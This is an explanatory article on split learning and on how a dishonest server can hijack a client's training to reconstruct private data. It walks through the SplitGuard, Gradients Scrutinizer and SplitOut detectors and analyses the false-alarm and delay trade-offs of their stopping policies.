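# Detection policies for noisy per-batch scores: single-score triggers, moving averages and group votes

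## Split learning, training hijacking and the client's decision to stop

Split learning lets two parties train one neural network when one has the data and the other has the computing power. The data holder (the client) runs the first few layers and the other party (the server) runs the rest, so the raw data never leaves the client. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, proposed the method with health care and finance in mind, where privacy obligations often rule out pooling records. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, developed versions for medical institutions, such as a radiology center that wants a better diagnostic model but isn't allowed to share its images. The method has since spread to language models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*,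 describe organizations that adapt billion-parameter models to private text while holding only a small fraction of the parameters.

Split learning is vulnerable because the server determines what the client's layers learn. A dishonest server can reshape those layers until it can reconstruct the private data from their outputs. The client's main protection is to notice in time and stop training, but its evidence is noisy.

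### One round of training

A batch is a small group of training examples, often 64, that goes through the network together. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much the error (the "loss") would change if each quantity in the network changed a little. Training uses these numbers to adjust the network in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

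Gradients come out of a network back to front. The last layer's gradient comes first, and each earlier layer needs only the gradient from the layer after it, which is why two parties can share the work. In the simplest version a round goes like this:

1. The client runs a batch $X$ through its layers, $f$, and gets the output $f(X)$ of its last layer (the "cut layer").
2. The client sends $f(X)$ to the server, along with the labels $y$, meaning the right answers for that batch.
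3. The server runs $f(X)$ through its own layers, $s$, and compares the result with the labels to get the loss.
4. The server works backward through its layers, updates them, and ends up with the gradient of the loss with respect to $f(X)$.
5. The server sends that gradient, and no other, to the client.
6. The client continues backward from there and updates $f$.

Mathematically, this is the same computation as ordinary training, except that intermediate results pass between machines. Gupta and Raskar tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. Their network reached 92.43% accuracy when trained over several agents and 92.45% when trained on a single machine.

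Labels can be as sensitive as the data (a diagnosis, for instance), so in a second version, called U-shaped, the client keeps the labels. It also keeps the last few layers of the network as well as the first few. The server runs the middle layers and returns their output to the client, which finishes the forward pass, computes the loss and sends a gradient back. The server carries that gradient backward through the middle layers and returns the result to the client's first layers, as in steps 4 and 5. This doubles the traffic, as Liu and colleagues note, but it is nearly necessary for language models. Their labels are the input text shifted by one position, so sending the labels amounts to sending the text.

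Several clients can take turns training, each starting from the $f$ that the previous client left. Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023) point out in *SplitOut* that this is logically equivalent to a single client holding all the data, so one client is enough for what follows.

### How a server hijacks the training

Early arguments that split learning is private assumed that the server would only observe. Gupta and Raskar argued that the server would need the client's parameters to invert the client's outputs, and that it could not find them by search. A fully connected layer with $N$ outputs has at least $N!$ equivalent arrangements. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, trying one arrangement per second would take longer than the current age of the universe.

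In training hijacking, the server sends gradients for a goal of its own instead of the agreed task. It doesn't need to search for the client's network $f$ because it can decide what $f$ becomes. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) introduced the best-known case, the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA), in *Unleashing the Tiger*. Their attacker doesn't know the architecture of $f$, its weights, or even what task the client thinks it is training. It needs only a public dataset $X_{pub}$ of the same general kind as the private data $X_{priv}$, such as photographs of faces if the client has photographs of faces. The two sets need not share any images.

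The server discards its half of the agreed network and trains three networks of its own. Two of them form an autoencoder, which is a pair consisting of an encoder $\tilde f$ that turns an image into a list of features and a decoder $\tilde f^{-1}$ that turns the features back into the image. The server trains the pair on public data to minimize

$$d\big(\tilde f^{-1}(\tilde f(X_{pub})),\, X_{pub}\big),$$

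where $d$ measures the distance between two images. The server now has a code that it can read. What remains is to get the client to write in it.

For that the server uses the third network, a discriminator $D$. It takes a list of features and outputs the probability that they came from the server's encoder and not from the client. The server trains it to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \log\big(1 - D(\tilde f(X_{pub}))\big) + \log D(f(X_{priv})),$$

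which pushes $D$ toward 1 on the encoder's features and toward 0 on the client's. The gradient that goes back to the client in step 5 comes from a loss that pulls the opposite way:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \log\big(1 - D(f(X_{priv}))\big).$$

This loss falls as $D$ misclassifies more of the client's outputs as the encoder's. So each update the client applies in step 6 moves $f$ a little closer to producing features like the encoder's. Once the two sets of features overlap well enough, the server feeds the client's outputs to its decoder, and the result, $\tilde f^{-1}(f(X_{priv}))$, approximates the private images.

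The attack can work even when the server's public data differ from the client's private data. Pasquini and colleagues attacked one collection of face photographs using a differently composed collection as the public set, and the reconstructions were almost as good. In another test, they removed a digit from the public set of handwritten numerals, and the attack still recovered the client's images of that digit, usually with only slightly more error. If the server replaces the decoder with a classifier, it can infer a single attribute, such as the sex of the person in a photograph, with over 90% accuracy and in fewer rounds. Other attackers have used the same approach to plant backdoors in the client's layers. In *SplitOut*, Erdoğan and colleagues observe that every hijacking attack published up to then began by aligning the client's features with those of a model the attacker controls.

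Under FSHA, the client's loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ contains no labels, so randomizing them would not change the gradient. In honest training, the loss compares $s(f(X))$ with $y$, so different labels produce different gradients. Detectors score this difference, each with its own formula. Keeping the labels private does not prevent the attack, because in U-shaped split learning the server can send made-up numbers to the client's final layers, ignore the gradient that comes back, and send its own malicious gradient to the first layers.

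### Why the client cannot ask for an accuracy test

An obvious check would be whether the model is improving at the agreed task. In federated learning, the main alternative to split learning, each client has the whole network and can measure its accuracy directly. A split-learning client has only part of the network, so it can't measure accuracy without the server.

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), who introduced the first detector for these attacks in *SplitGuard*, explain why a client can't trust an accuracy test that depends on the server. The server can train a legitimate model on the side, using the outputs the client already sends, and use that model whenever someone asks about accuracy. Any check that relies on the server's knowing cooperation fails in the same way. The U-shaped version has the same weakness even though the client computes the loss itself, because the inputs to the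 client's last layers still come from the server. The server could produce those inputs with the legitimate model while sending hijacked gradients to the first layers. Pasquini and colleagues add that where clients use the server's reported validation error to decide when to stop training, the server can keep them training for as long as the attack needs.

Prevention looks no more promising. Pasquini and colleagues saw no way to take control of the learning process away from the server without redesigning the protocol from scratch. Five years later, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) still listed the lack of robust ways to verify training integrity among split learning's limitations.

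### The decision problem

The client has some time to detect FSHA because the attack is an iterative optimization that needs many batches to work. In the original experiments, the server accurately reconstructed simple images (handwritten digits, pictures of clothing) within about 1,000 iterations, while handwritten characters from many alphabets took about 2,000 and celebrity faces about 3,000. One epoch of the digit dataset MNIST is 938 batches of 64 images. A client that stops early enough reveals little, but reconstructions sharpen gradually, so every extra batch under attack helps the server somewhat.

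The client computes scores from the gradients it receives in step 5. In SplitGuard, a low score is suspicious. The client also needs a decision policy, which is a rule for deciding from the scores so far whether to report an attack. Reporting an attack means stopping, because the client can't correct a gradient it doesn't trust. If the server was honest, the client loses a useful collaboration.

This requires the client to have some control over its own software. Erdoğan and colleagues contrast a group of hospitals, which can run any checks they like, with the users of a phone app whose developer also runs the server. The app's users cannot run a detector unless someone else, such as the maker of the operating system, builds one in.

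Three quantities describe how well a policy does:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of honest runs in which the policy reports an attack at any point.
- The **true positive rate** is the share of attacked runs in which it reports the attack.
- The **detection delay** is the number of batches from the start of the attack to the alarm. Some papers give the batch number of the alarm and others give the share of an epoch that has passed. In most published experiments the attack starts with the first batch, so these amount to the same thing.

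The true and false positive rates both count whole runs, which makes a low false positive rate much harder to achieve than it may sound. Suppose that in honest training each score had a 1% chance of looking suspicious, independently of the others, and that a run produced 90 scores. A policy that stopped at the first suspicious score would then stop $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%, of honest runs. Real scores are not independent, so this example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The true positive rate can also make a policy look better than it is. A rule that catches every attack after the server has already recovered legible images has a perfect true positive rate but protects very little, so the delay needs to be reported too.

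Shortening the detection delay tends to raise the false positive rate. Here are two invented runs, one with an honest server and one with a server that hijacks training from the start. The client treats any score below 0.9 as suspicious.

| Score number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Hijacking server | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

After the first score, the client cannot tell which run it is in. The low score in the honest run is realistic, because an untrained network behaves more or less at random, and Erdoğan and colleagues name this as the main cause of their false alarms. A client that stops at the first score below 0.9 detects the hijacker immediately but also leaves the honest server. A client that waits for three scores and averages them gets 0.91 in the honest run and continues, while in the hijacked run it gets 0.66 and stops.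 It avoids the false alarm but has to wait for two more scores.

SplitGuard computes a score only after a fake batch, which is a batch with randomized labels that the client sends as a test. In the original experiments, each batch had a 10% chance of being fake, so waiting for two more scores gave the attacker about 20 more batches. With a threshold of 0.8, the impatient client would not stop training with the honest server, but it would catch the hijacker one score later than before. With the score fixed, a client that wants to catch attacks sooner will usually have to stop more honest runs. Only a score that separates the two kinds of server more cleanly would let the client catch attacks sooner and also stop fewer honest runs.

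The standard policies for making this choice come from Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, who posted SplitGuard as a preprint in 2021 and published it in 2022 at WPES, a workshop on electronic privacy. *Fast* ignores an initial warm-up period and then reports an attack if the latest score is below the threshold. *Avg-k* reports an attack if the mean of the last $k$ scores is below the threshold. *Voting* waits for a set number of scores, divides them into groups, and reports an attack if most of the group means are below the threshold. In the example, the impatient client used *Fast* without a warm-up, and the patient one used *Avg-3*. The researchers tested all three policies at a threshold of 0.9 and offered them as basic examples, expecting clients to design more elaborate ones for their own settings.

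## How gradients become a suspicion score

Three published detectors can supply the evidence a decision policy needs. SplitGuard sends the server some batches with wrong labels and measures how much the gradients change. Gradients Scrutinizer measures whether examples with the same label get similar gradients. SplitOut compares the server's gradients with honest ones that the client computed beforehand on its own. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still present these three as the ways to catch a hijacking server by monitoring its gradients.

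### Wrong labels as a test

SplitGuard ignores the first $N$ batches. After that, each batch has probability $P_F$ of becoming a fake batch, for which the client sends the usual outputs $f(X)$ but randomizes a share $B_F$ of the labels. Because a random label can be correct by chance, Erdoğan and colleagues suggest numbering the $L$ classes, adding a random whole number from 1 to $L-1$ to each label, and keeping the remainder after division by $L$.

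Honest training moves the network toward parameters that give high accuracy on the true labels and therefore low accuracy on wrong ones. A fake batch has wrong labels, so its gradient pushes the network away from those parameters. Erdoğan and colleagues therefore expect fake gradients to be larger than regular ones and to point in a different direction. Under FSHA, the loss ignores the labels, so a fake batch produces an ordinary gradient.

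The client backpropagates each gradient to its first layer and stores the result. Gradients from fake batches go into a set $F$. The client assigns each of the others at random, with equal probability, to $R_1$ or $R_2$, which together make up $R$. It doesn't update its own layers after a fake batch. An honest server can't tell which batches are fake, so it trains on the wrong labels, but this seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. With $P_F = 0.1$ and every label in the fake batches randomized, MNIST accuracy after one epoch was 97.29%, against 97.52% without SplitGuard.

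After each fake batch, the client compares $F$ with $R$ in two ways. The magnitude difference $d$ is the gap between the average lengths of the gradients in two sets $A$ and $B$:

$$d(A,B) = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\lVert a\rVert - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\lVert b\rVert\right|.$$

The angle $\theta$ compares directions. The client adds up the gradients in each set, giving $\bar A$ and $\bar B$, and takes the angle between the two sums:

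$$\theta(A,B) = \arccos\frac{\bar A\cdot\bar B}{\lVert\bar A\rVert\,\lVert\bar B\rVert}.$$

It also computes both quantities for $R_1$ and $R_2$. These sets differ only by chance, so they give a baseline for how far apart two piles of regular gradients usually are. The raw value combines all four numbers:

$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\,d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\,d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2) + \varepsilon},$$

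where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula is easier to read after a little rearranging. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, and writing $w$ for $d(F,R)$ as a share of $d(F,R)+d(R_1,R_2)$, it becomes

$$S = w\,\theta(F,R) - (1-w)\,\theta(R_1,R_2).$$

So $S$ is a difference between two angles, and the magnitudes decide how much each angle counts. It always lies between $-\pi$ and $\pi$.

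A sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, then squashes $S$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha S)^{\beta}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ maps more of the positive values of $S$ to scores close to 1, and a larger $\beta$ lowers every score below 1. The preprint used $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=2$, and the published version used $\alpha=7$ and $\beta=1$. With the published values, the usual threshold of 0.9 corresponds to $S = (\ln 9)/7 \approx 0.31$ radians, or about 18 degrees.

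Here is an invented example with two-dimensional gradients and one gradient per set. Suppose $R_1$ contains $(4,3)$, of length 5, and $R_2$ contains $(3.6,\,4.8)$, of length 6. The baseline is $\theta(R_1,R_2)=0.284$ radians and $d(R_1,R_2)=1$. The regular gradients sum to $(7.6,\,7.8)$ and their average length is 5.5. The two columns differ only in the fake gradient.

| | Honest server | Hijacking server |
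|---|---|---|
| Fake gradient | $(0,\,10)$ | $(4.8,\,3.6)$ |
| Its length | 10 | 6 |
| $\theta(F,R)$ | 0.772 | 0.155 |
| $d(F,R)$ | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| $S$ | $(3.476-0.284)/5.5 = 0.58$ | $(0.077-0.284)/1.5 = -0.14$ |
| Score, $\sigma(7S)$ | 0.98 | 0.28 |

Scores from a hijacking server should be somewhat above 0.5. A perfectly even comparison would keep $S$ around zero and the score around 0.5, but with $P_F=0.1$ the set $F$ has only about a ninth as many gradients as $R$, and the average of a small sample varies more than that of a large one. If all the gradients came from one distribution and the angles were small, $\theta(F,R)$ would typically be about $\sqrt{2.5}\approx 1.6$ times $\theta(R_1,R_2)$, and the same goes for $d$. In the experiments with $\alpha=7$ and $\beta=1$, scores under FSHA stayed below 0.8, while honest scores came very close to 1. Those curves are averages over five runs,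 so the scores a client sees in its single run will be rougher.

### Similarity within and between classes

A server that recognizes the fake batches can defeat this test. Fu, Ma and colleagues built such an attack, SplitSpy, in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (2023). The server trains a legitimate model on the side. Examples that this model gets badly wrong probably have fake labels, so the server returns the legitimate model's gradients for them. They then designed Gradients Scrutinizer, which uses no fake batches and inspects only the gradients that the server returns during normal training, one for each example in the batch.

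An honest server's gradients should depend on the label. *Stiffness* (2019), a study of generalization in neural networks, examines how a small gradient step that reduces the loss on one example affects the loss on another. If the step has size $\varepsilon$ and the two examples have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the loss on the second changes by about $-\varepsilon\, g_1\cdot g_2$, so learning one example helps with the other when their gradients point the same way. In a classifier, examples of the same class tend to help each other more than examples of different classes do.

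Fu and colleagues support the idea with a two-part proof. If the average gradient were the same for two classes in honest training, each update would shift the centers of both classes by the same amount. The distance between them would never change, and the network could not learn to tell the classes apart. Since it does learn, the averages must differ. For FSHA, they argue that the averages must be equal because the loss has no label in it. This does not strictly follow, because the loss still depends on the image, and images of the same class look alike, so their gradients could be somewhat similar even under attack. In practice, the detector only needs the difference to be clearly larger in honest training than under attack, so the difference under attack need not be exactly zero.

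At step $i$, the client takes every pair of gradients in the batch and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It puts same-label pairs in a set $S^s(i)$ and different-label pairs in a set $S^d(i)$. Three measures follow:

- The **set gap** $G$ is the average of $S^s(i)$ minus the average of $S^d(i)$. Honest training should give a large gap.
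- The **fitting error** $E$ measures how erratic training is. The client fits one quadratic curve to the history of same-label averages and another to the history of different-label averages, then measures how far the averages stray from the curves. The discriminator in FSHA makes training less stable than ordinary classification, so the error should be larger under attack.
- The **overlapping ratio** $V$ compares the ranges of the two sets after removing extreme values. It divides the length of the shared range by the length of the combined range, so 0 means complete separation and 1 means identical ranges.

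The detection score multiplies transformed versions of all three:

$$DS = \sigma\big(\lambda_{ds}(\hat G\,\hat E\,\hat V - \alpha)\big),$$

$$\hat G = G^{\lambda_g},\quad \hat E = -\log(\lambda_e E + \varepsilon_e),\quad \hat V = -\log(\lambda_v V + \varepsilon_v).$$

This $\alpha$ is a different constant from SplitGuard's. Fu and colleagues tuned the constants on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, against the hardest of their attacks, and used the same values for the other datasets: $\lambda_{ds}=6$, $\lambda_g=0.8$, $\lambda_e=9$, $\lambda_v=0.1$, $\varepsilon_e=e^{-3}$, $\varepsilon_v=e^{-1}$ and $\alpha=0.8$. A score below 0.49 is suspicious.

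Fitting error affects the score more than overlap does. Complete overlap lowers $\hat V$ only from 1 to 0.76, while a fitting error of 0.1 lowers $\hat E$ from 3 almost to zero, which brings the whole product almost to zero too. Even with perfectly smooth curves and no overlap, the score reaches 0.49 only if the set gap is at least about 0.19. An honest run therefore needs both a clear difference between classes and fairly steady training.

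### Simulated honest training as a reference

Gradients Scrutinizer has seven constants to set besides its threshold, and SplitGuard also requires choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Erdoğan and colleagues designed SplitOut to avoid most of this tuning by giving the client some examples of honest gradients to compare with.

Before split learning begins, the client builds its own copy of the server's layers and trains the whole network for one epoch on about 1% of its data. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, that is seven to nine batches of 64 images. The client records the gradients that the simulated server layers pass back to its own layers. It needs to know the server's architecture, or a good approximation, but not the server's parameters. The simulation takes computing time, which the client may have joined split learning to save. In an earlier version of the work, Erdoğan and colleagues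 put the overhead at about 35% of normal training time for most datasets and 55% for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, compared with less than 10% for SplitGuard.

During the real training, a standard algorithm called the local outlier factor (LOF) judges each gradient from the server. It asks whether a point lies in a much emptier neighborhood than its neighbors do. For a point $p$ and a chosen number of neighbors $k$, it works like this:

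1. Find the $k$ recorded gradients nearest to $p$.
2. For each neighbor $q$, compute the reachability distance $r(p,q)=\max\big(d_k(q),\,\text{dist}(p,q)\big)$, where $d_k(q)$ is the distance from $q$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbor. Taking the maximum stops tiny distances from distorting the result.
3. Average the reachability distances and invert the average. This gives the local reachability density of $p$, written $LRD(p)$, which is high where points are close together.
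4. Divide the average density of the neighbors by the density of $p$:

$$LOF(p) = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{q} LRD(q)}{LRD(p)}.$$

(The SplitOut preprint has $d_k(p)$ in step 2. The version here is the standard one, which the scikit-learn software library also uses.)

A LOF near 1 means $p$ is about as crowded as its neighbors, and a LOF well above 1 marks it as an outlier. So a high LOF is suspicious, whereas SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer treat low scores as suspicious. Suppose three honest gradients sit on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and $k=2$. A new gradient at 1.5 has a LOF of about 0.9, and one at 10 has a LOF of about 5. SplitOut passes only the label, "inlier" or "outlier", to its decision rule.

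Erdoğan and colleagues found that the largest possible $k$, one less than the number of recorded gradients, worked best on all their datasets. With so few recorded gradients, this means comparing each new one with nearly all of them.

Distances in very high-dimensional spaces are often uninformative, so it is a little surprising that this works. On the project page, Erdoğan and colleagues explain it with measurements from CIFAR-10. Honest gradients form a tight cluster, and hijacked gradients are spread around it. A hijacked gradient is on average closer to the honest ones than to other hijacked ones, but its neighborhood is still sparse, which is what LOF detects.

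### Why honest training can look suspicious

Each of these methods can give a bad reading for an honest server. For SplitGuard, Erdoğan and colleagues use classification accuracy to explain why scores are low while the model is still untrained. If the model classifies a share $A$ of regular examples correctly, its expected accuracy on a fake batch is

$$A_F = A(1-B_F) + \frac{B_F(1-A)}{L}.$$

The first term covers the examples whose labels are unchanged. The second covers wrong guesses that happen to match the new random label. With ten classes and fully randomized labels, an untrained model that guesses at random has $A=10\%$ and $A_F=9\%$. Wrong labels make almost no difference to it, so fake and regular gradients look alike and the score is low. Once the model reaches 98% accuracy, as on MNIST, $A_F$ is 0.2% and the two kinds of batch are easy to tell apart.

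The warm-up index $N$ skips the worst of this period. Erdoğan and colleagues set it to 20 batches for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. Harder tasks also produce a weaker signal after the warm-up. During the first epoch of honest training, $\theta(F,R)$ exceeded $\theta(R_1,R_2)$ by around 60 degrees on MNIST, 30 on Fashion-MNIST and only 10 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy at the end of that epoch was roughly 98%, 88% and 50%, respectively.

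In honest training $d(F,R)$ is the larger of the two magnitude differences, so $w$ in the rearranged formula is above one half and $S$ is at least half the gap between the angles. This minimum is about 30 degrees on MNIST, 15 on Fashion-MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10, while a score of 0.9 requires 18. An honest CIFAR-10 run can still score close to 1, but only if fake gradients are also much longer than regular ones, and the difference in length is smaller on CIFAR-10 too. A modest fluctuation can therefore push an honest score below the threshold.

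Gradients Scrutinizer has few same-label pairs to average when batches are small. A batch of 64 contains 2,016 pairs of examples, of which about 200 share a label if there are ten equally common classes. A batch of 16 contains 120 pairs, of which about 12 share a label, so one odd image can move the average a lot. Fu and colleagues found that the similarities fluctuated more at batch size 16 and that detection got worse, while results at batch size 32 were much like those at 64. Uneven class sizes also made the similarities noisier, but the detection score got worse only on MNIST.

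SplitOut's weak point is its reference collection. Shabbir and colleagues observe that gradient-based detectors depend on an accurate profile of normal training, and SplitOut builds its profile from a handful of batches at the start. Honest gradients can drift away from that profile as the real model improves. Erdoğan and colleagues found that honest gradients from the second epoch could look like outliers next to a small sample from the first.

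### Memory and correlation

How much noise a client can remove by averaging several scores depends on whether the scores are independent, and SplitGuard's are far from independent. This is a deduction from the published algorithm, not a measured result. The sets $F$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ start empty, and the client only adds to them. The fiftieth score therefore uses 50 fake gradients, 49 of which were already in the forty-ninth score. The regular gradients overlap just as heavily.

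A simplified case gives an idea of the strength of this effect. If a client keeps a running average of independent measurements, the correlation between the average after $m$ measurements and the average after $n$ is $\sqrt{m/n}$ (for $m<n$). For the forty-first and fiftieth values it is about 0.91, and any two values in between have a higher correlation. Now take $k$ scores, each with variance $v$, where every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their mean is

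$$\frac{v}{k}\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big).$$

The variance of the average of ten scores is 10% of $v$ if the scores are independent but 91% if $\rho=0.9$, so averaging highly correlated scores removes little of the noise. These figures won't apply exactly to SplitGuard, because real gradients change during training and its score isn't a simple average. Still, ten consecutive SplitGuard scores should count as far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. Waiting helps mostly because the sets grow and the model improves.

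The same memory slows SplitGuard's response to a change in the server's behavior. Suppose $N=20$ and $P_F=0.1$, and a server trains honestly until batch 500 and then attacks. By then $F$ holds about 48 honest gradients. Fifty batches into the attack, $F$ has gained about five hijacked gradients, or 9% of the total. Hijacked gradients would make up half of the set only after about 480 batches of attack, which would continue past the end of an MNIST epoch. The dilution would be less severe if hijacked gradients were much longer than honest ones, because long vectors dominate a sum, and more severe if they were shorter.

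Early noise persists for the same reason, since gradients from just after batch $N$ stay in the sums permanently. Erdoğan and colleagues suggest raising $N$ during a run if the scores look unreliable, but this works only if the client has stored the individual gradients. Elsewhere they recommend keeping only running totals to save memory, and a client that does so can't remove the old gradients later. Storing the gradients takes little memory at the scale of their experiments, where each gradient took 2.304 kilobytes and a full CIFAR-10 epoch would take about 1.8 megabytes.

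Gradients Scrutinizer relies less on earlier batches. Its set gap and overlapping ratio come from the current batch alone, so they can react to a switch immediately. Only its fitting error covers every step so far. A SplitOut verdict depends on one new gradient and a fixed reference collection, so earlier gradients from the server cannot dilute it. Its errors can still cluster, because an unrepresentative reference collection biases every verdict in the run.

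### How often the evidence arrives

Unlike SplitGuard, which has to wait for a fake batch, the other two detectors produce a result for every batch once they have started. For an MNIST epoch of 938 batches, with $P_F=0.1$ and $N=20$, the difference looks like this:

| Detector | First result | Results per epoch | Data behind each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard | First fake batch after the warm-up | About 92 | All gradients since the warm-up |
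| Gradients Scrutinizer | Batch 50 | About 890 | Current batch, plus curves fitted to all batches so far |
| SplitOut | Batch 1 | 938 | One gradient and the reference collection |

Ten SplitGuard scores therefore take about 100 batches to collect, while ten SplitOut verdicts take only ten batches. The wait between SplitGuard scores also varies, because the client picks the fake batches at random. At $P_F=0.1$, there is a 12% probability that the next 20 batches will all be regular and the client will get no new SplitGuard score. A higher $P_F$ would shorten the wait but train an honest server on more wrong labels.

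More frequent results aren't necessarily better. Each SplitOut verdict is based on a single gradient. When Erdoğan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data as reference, 98% of honest runs produced at least one "outlier" verdict.

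## Single-score triggers and moving averages

Two of SplitGuard's three policies, *Fast* and *Avg-k*, take one line of code each. The client keeps a list `S` of its scores so far and runs one of these functions when it wants a decision:

```
def fast(S, T=0.9):
    return S[-1] < T

def avg_k(S, k, T=0.9):
    return mean(S[-k:]) < T
```

`S[-1]` is the latest score, `S[-k:]` is the last $k$ scores, and $T$ is the threshold. The client stops training if the rule returns true. *Fast* is *Avg-k* with $k=1$.

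Erdoğan and colleagues intended *Fast* for clients that want the earliest possible alarm and can tolerate false ones. They describe *Avg-k* as a middle ground between *Fast* and *Voting*. They justify using some history by noting that a drop to 0.5 after scores close to 1 doesn't prove hijacking, nor does a jump to 1 prove honesty if the score soon falls back to 0.5.

A client that implements the pseudocode needs an extra check that $k$ scores exist. In Python, `S[-10:]` returns the whole list if it has fewer than ten items, so *Avg-10*, taken literally, would make its first decision on a single score, as *Fast* does. The reported alarm times for *Avg-k* are late enough to show that Erdoğan and colleagues waited for a full window.

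### One check or many?

The published descriptions of *Fast* don't make clear how often a client should check. Erdoğan and colleagues tell the client to fix an early batch index and report an attack if the last score is below 0.9 "after that index". This could mean a single check when training reaches the index, or a check after every score from then on.

The rest of the protocol suggests that the client checks repeatedly. In SplitGuard's training algorithm, the client calls its decision function after every fake batch. *Defense Mechanisms Against Training-Hijacking Attacks in Split Learning* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) adds that the client stops as soon as it detects an attack.

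However, *Fast* stopped 20% of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and *Avg-10* stopped 29%, which is inconsistent with a version of *Fast* that checks every score from the first one. If the mean of ten scores is below 0.9, at least one of them must be too, so on the same runs that version would raise at least as many false alarms as *Avg-10*.

Perhaps the researchers tested the two policies on different sets of 100 runs, in which case a gap of nine runs could be luck. Or perhaps *Fast* skipped the earliest scores. The alarm times fit the second explanation better. On CIFAR-10, *Fast* caught the attack at batch 88 on average, but the first score should arrive around batch 60, and scores under FSHA are usually well below 0.9. A client that ignored everything before about batch 80 and then checked each score would fit both numbers, as would a client that checked only once. The MNIST figures don't help,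 because Erdoğan and colleagues report an average alarm at batch 15, before the 20-batch warm-up ended and any score could exist.

A client that checks once risks only one false alarm, however long training lasts, but it misses any attack that starts after the check. Checking repeatedly can catch later attacks, but every score adds another chance of a false alarm.

### How false alarms accumulate

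If an honest score falls below the threshold with probability $p$ at each check, $n$ independent checks give a false positive rate of

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The first false alarm comes at check $m$ with probability $(1-p)^{m-1}p$. The average of $m$ is $1/p$, which statisticians call the average run length.

The value of $p$ implied by the 20% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 depends on how often *Fast* checks. If it checks once, $p$ is 20%, and one honest run in five has a low score at that check. If it checks every score, the first epoch contains about 73 checks, and a $p$ of about 0.3% gives the same false positive rate. The average run length is then about 330 scores, or 3,300 batches, which is more than four epochs. So a client can have an average run length of four epochs and still leave one honest server in five during the first epoch. With a constant $p$, a false alarm is as likely at the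 first check as at any later one, so many runs end long before the average.

The formula assumes that checks are independent, so it needs a correction for real scores, which may be correlated. Whatever the correlation, the false positive rate is at least $p$ and at most $np$. It is close to $p$ if the scores in a run tend to be all high or all low, and it reaches $np$ only if no run has more than one low score. SplitGuard's scores overlap heavily, so its true rate is probably lower than the formula gives.

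The other correction is for change over time. An untrained network produces low scores even with an honest server, so $p$ starts high and falls. Erdoğan and colleagues consider the first epoch the least favorable time for detection for this reason. With a separate probability $p_i$ for each check, the false positive rate becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Suppose that each of the first five checks has a 4% chance of a false alarm and every later check has a 0.01% chance. The false positive rate over the 73 checks of an epoch is then 19%, almost the same as with a constant 0.3% chance per check. But over three epochs, or about 230 checks, it is 20%, compared with about 50% for the constant chance. Readers can therefore learn little about a longer run from a one-epoch false positive rate unless the researchers also report when the false alarms happened. If nearly all of them come early,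 the client should start checking later. If they are spread evenly, a later start hardly helps, and the client needs a lower threshold or averaging.

### The wait for a full window

*Avg-k* cannot decide until it has $k$ scores. Fake batches come every $1/P_F$ batches on average, so the $k$-th score arrives at about batch

$$N+\frac{k}{P_F}.$$

With $N=20$ and $P_F=0.1$, *Avg-10* can't report an attack before about batch 120, even if the server hijacks the training from the first batch and every score is terrible. The earliest possible report is at about batch 220 for *Avg-20* and about batch 520 for *Avg-50*, which is more than halfway through an MNIST epoch.

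These are averages, and the standard deviation of the waiting time is $\sqrt{k(1-P_F)}/P_F$, or 30 batches for *Avg-10*. A client could avoid the variation by sending a fake batch at every tenth step, but a server that noticed the pattern could behave honestly at those steps and misbehave at the others.

The reported alarm times fit the formula well. In the preprint, Erdoğan and colleagues give average alarm times on MNIST of 130, 230 and 530 batches for $k=10$, 20 and 50. On CIFAR-10, where $N$ is 50, the averages were 160, 260 and 560. Each CIFAR-10 alarm came ten batches later than the formula predicts, as if the client had waited for one extra score. So the delay depended almost entirely on when scores arrived, and the alarm came as soon as the window was full or one score later.

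CIFAR-100 is an exception. With $N=100$, *Avg-10* should need about 200 batches and *Avg-20* about 300, but the published alarm times are 0.14 and 0.26 of an epoch, or about batches 109 and 203. A client that ignores the first 100 batches can't have ten scores by batch 109. The times would make sense if they were counted from the end of the warm-up here, or if the warm-up was much shorter than reported. In the first case, the attacker had about 100 more batches than the figures suggest.

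A client can shorten the wait by raising $P_F$. At $P_F=0.2$, the tenth score would arrive around batch 70 instead of 120. But the client would then use a fifth of its data for detection instead of a tenth, which may be too much for a hospital with few images.

The wait comes mostly from SplitGuard's design rather than from averaging itself. Gradients Scrutinizer starts at batch 50 and, with a sliding window of ten, makes its first decision at batch 59. A window of ten therefore delays the first decision by nine batches with Gradients Scrutinizer, compared with about 90 with SplitGuard.

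### What averaging removes

Averaging delays detection but should make the evidence less noisy. Correlation between scores weakens this noise reduction. Because the correlation usually fades as batches get further apart, a realistic estimate of the noise reduction needs a separate correlation for each distance between batches.

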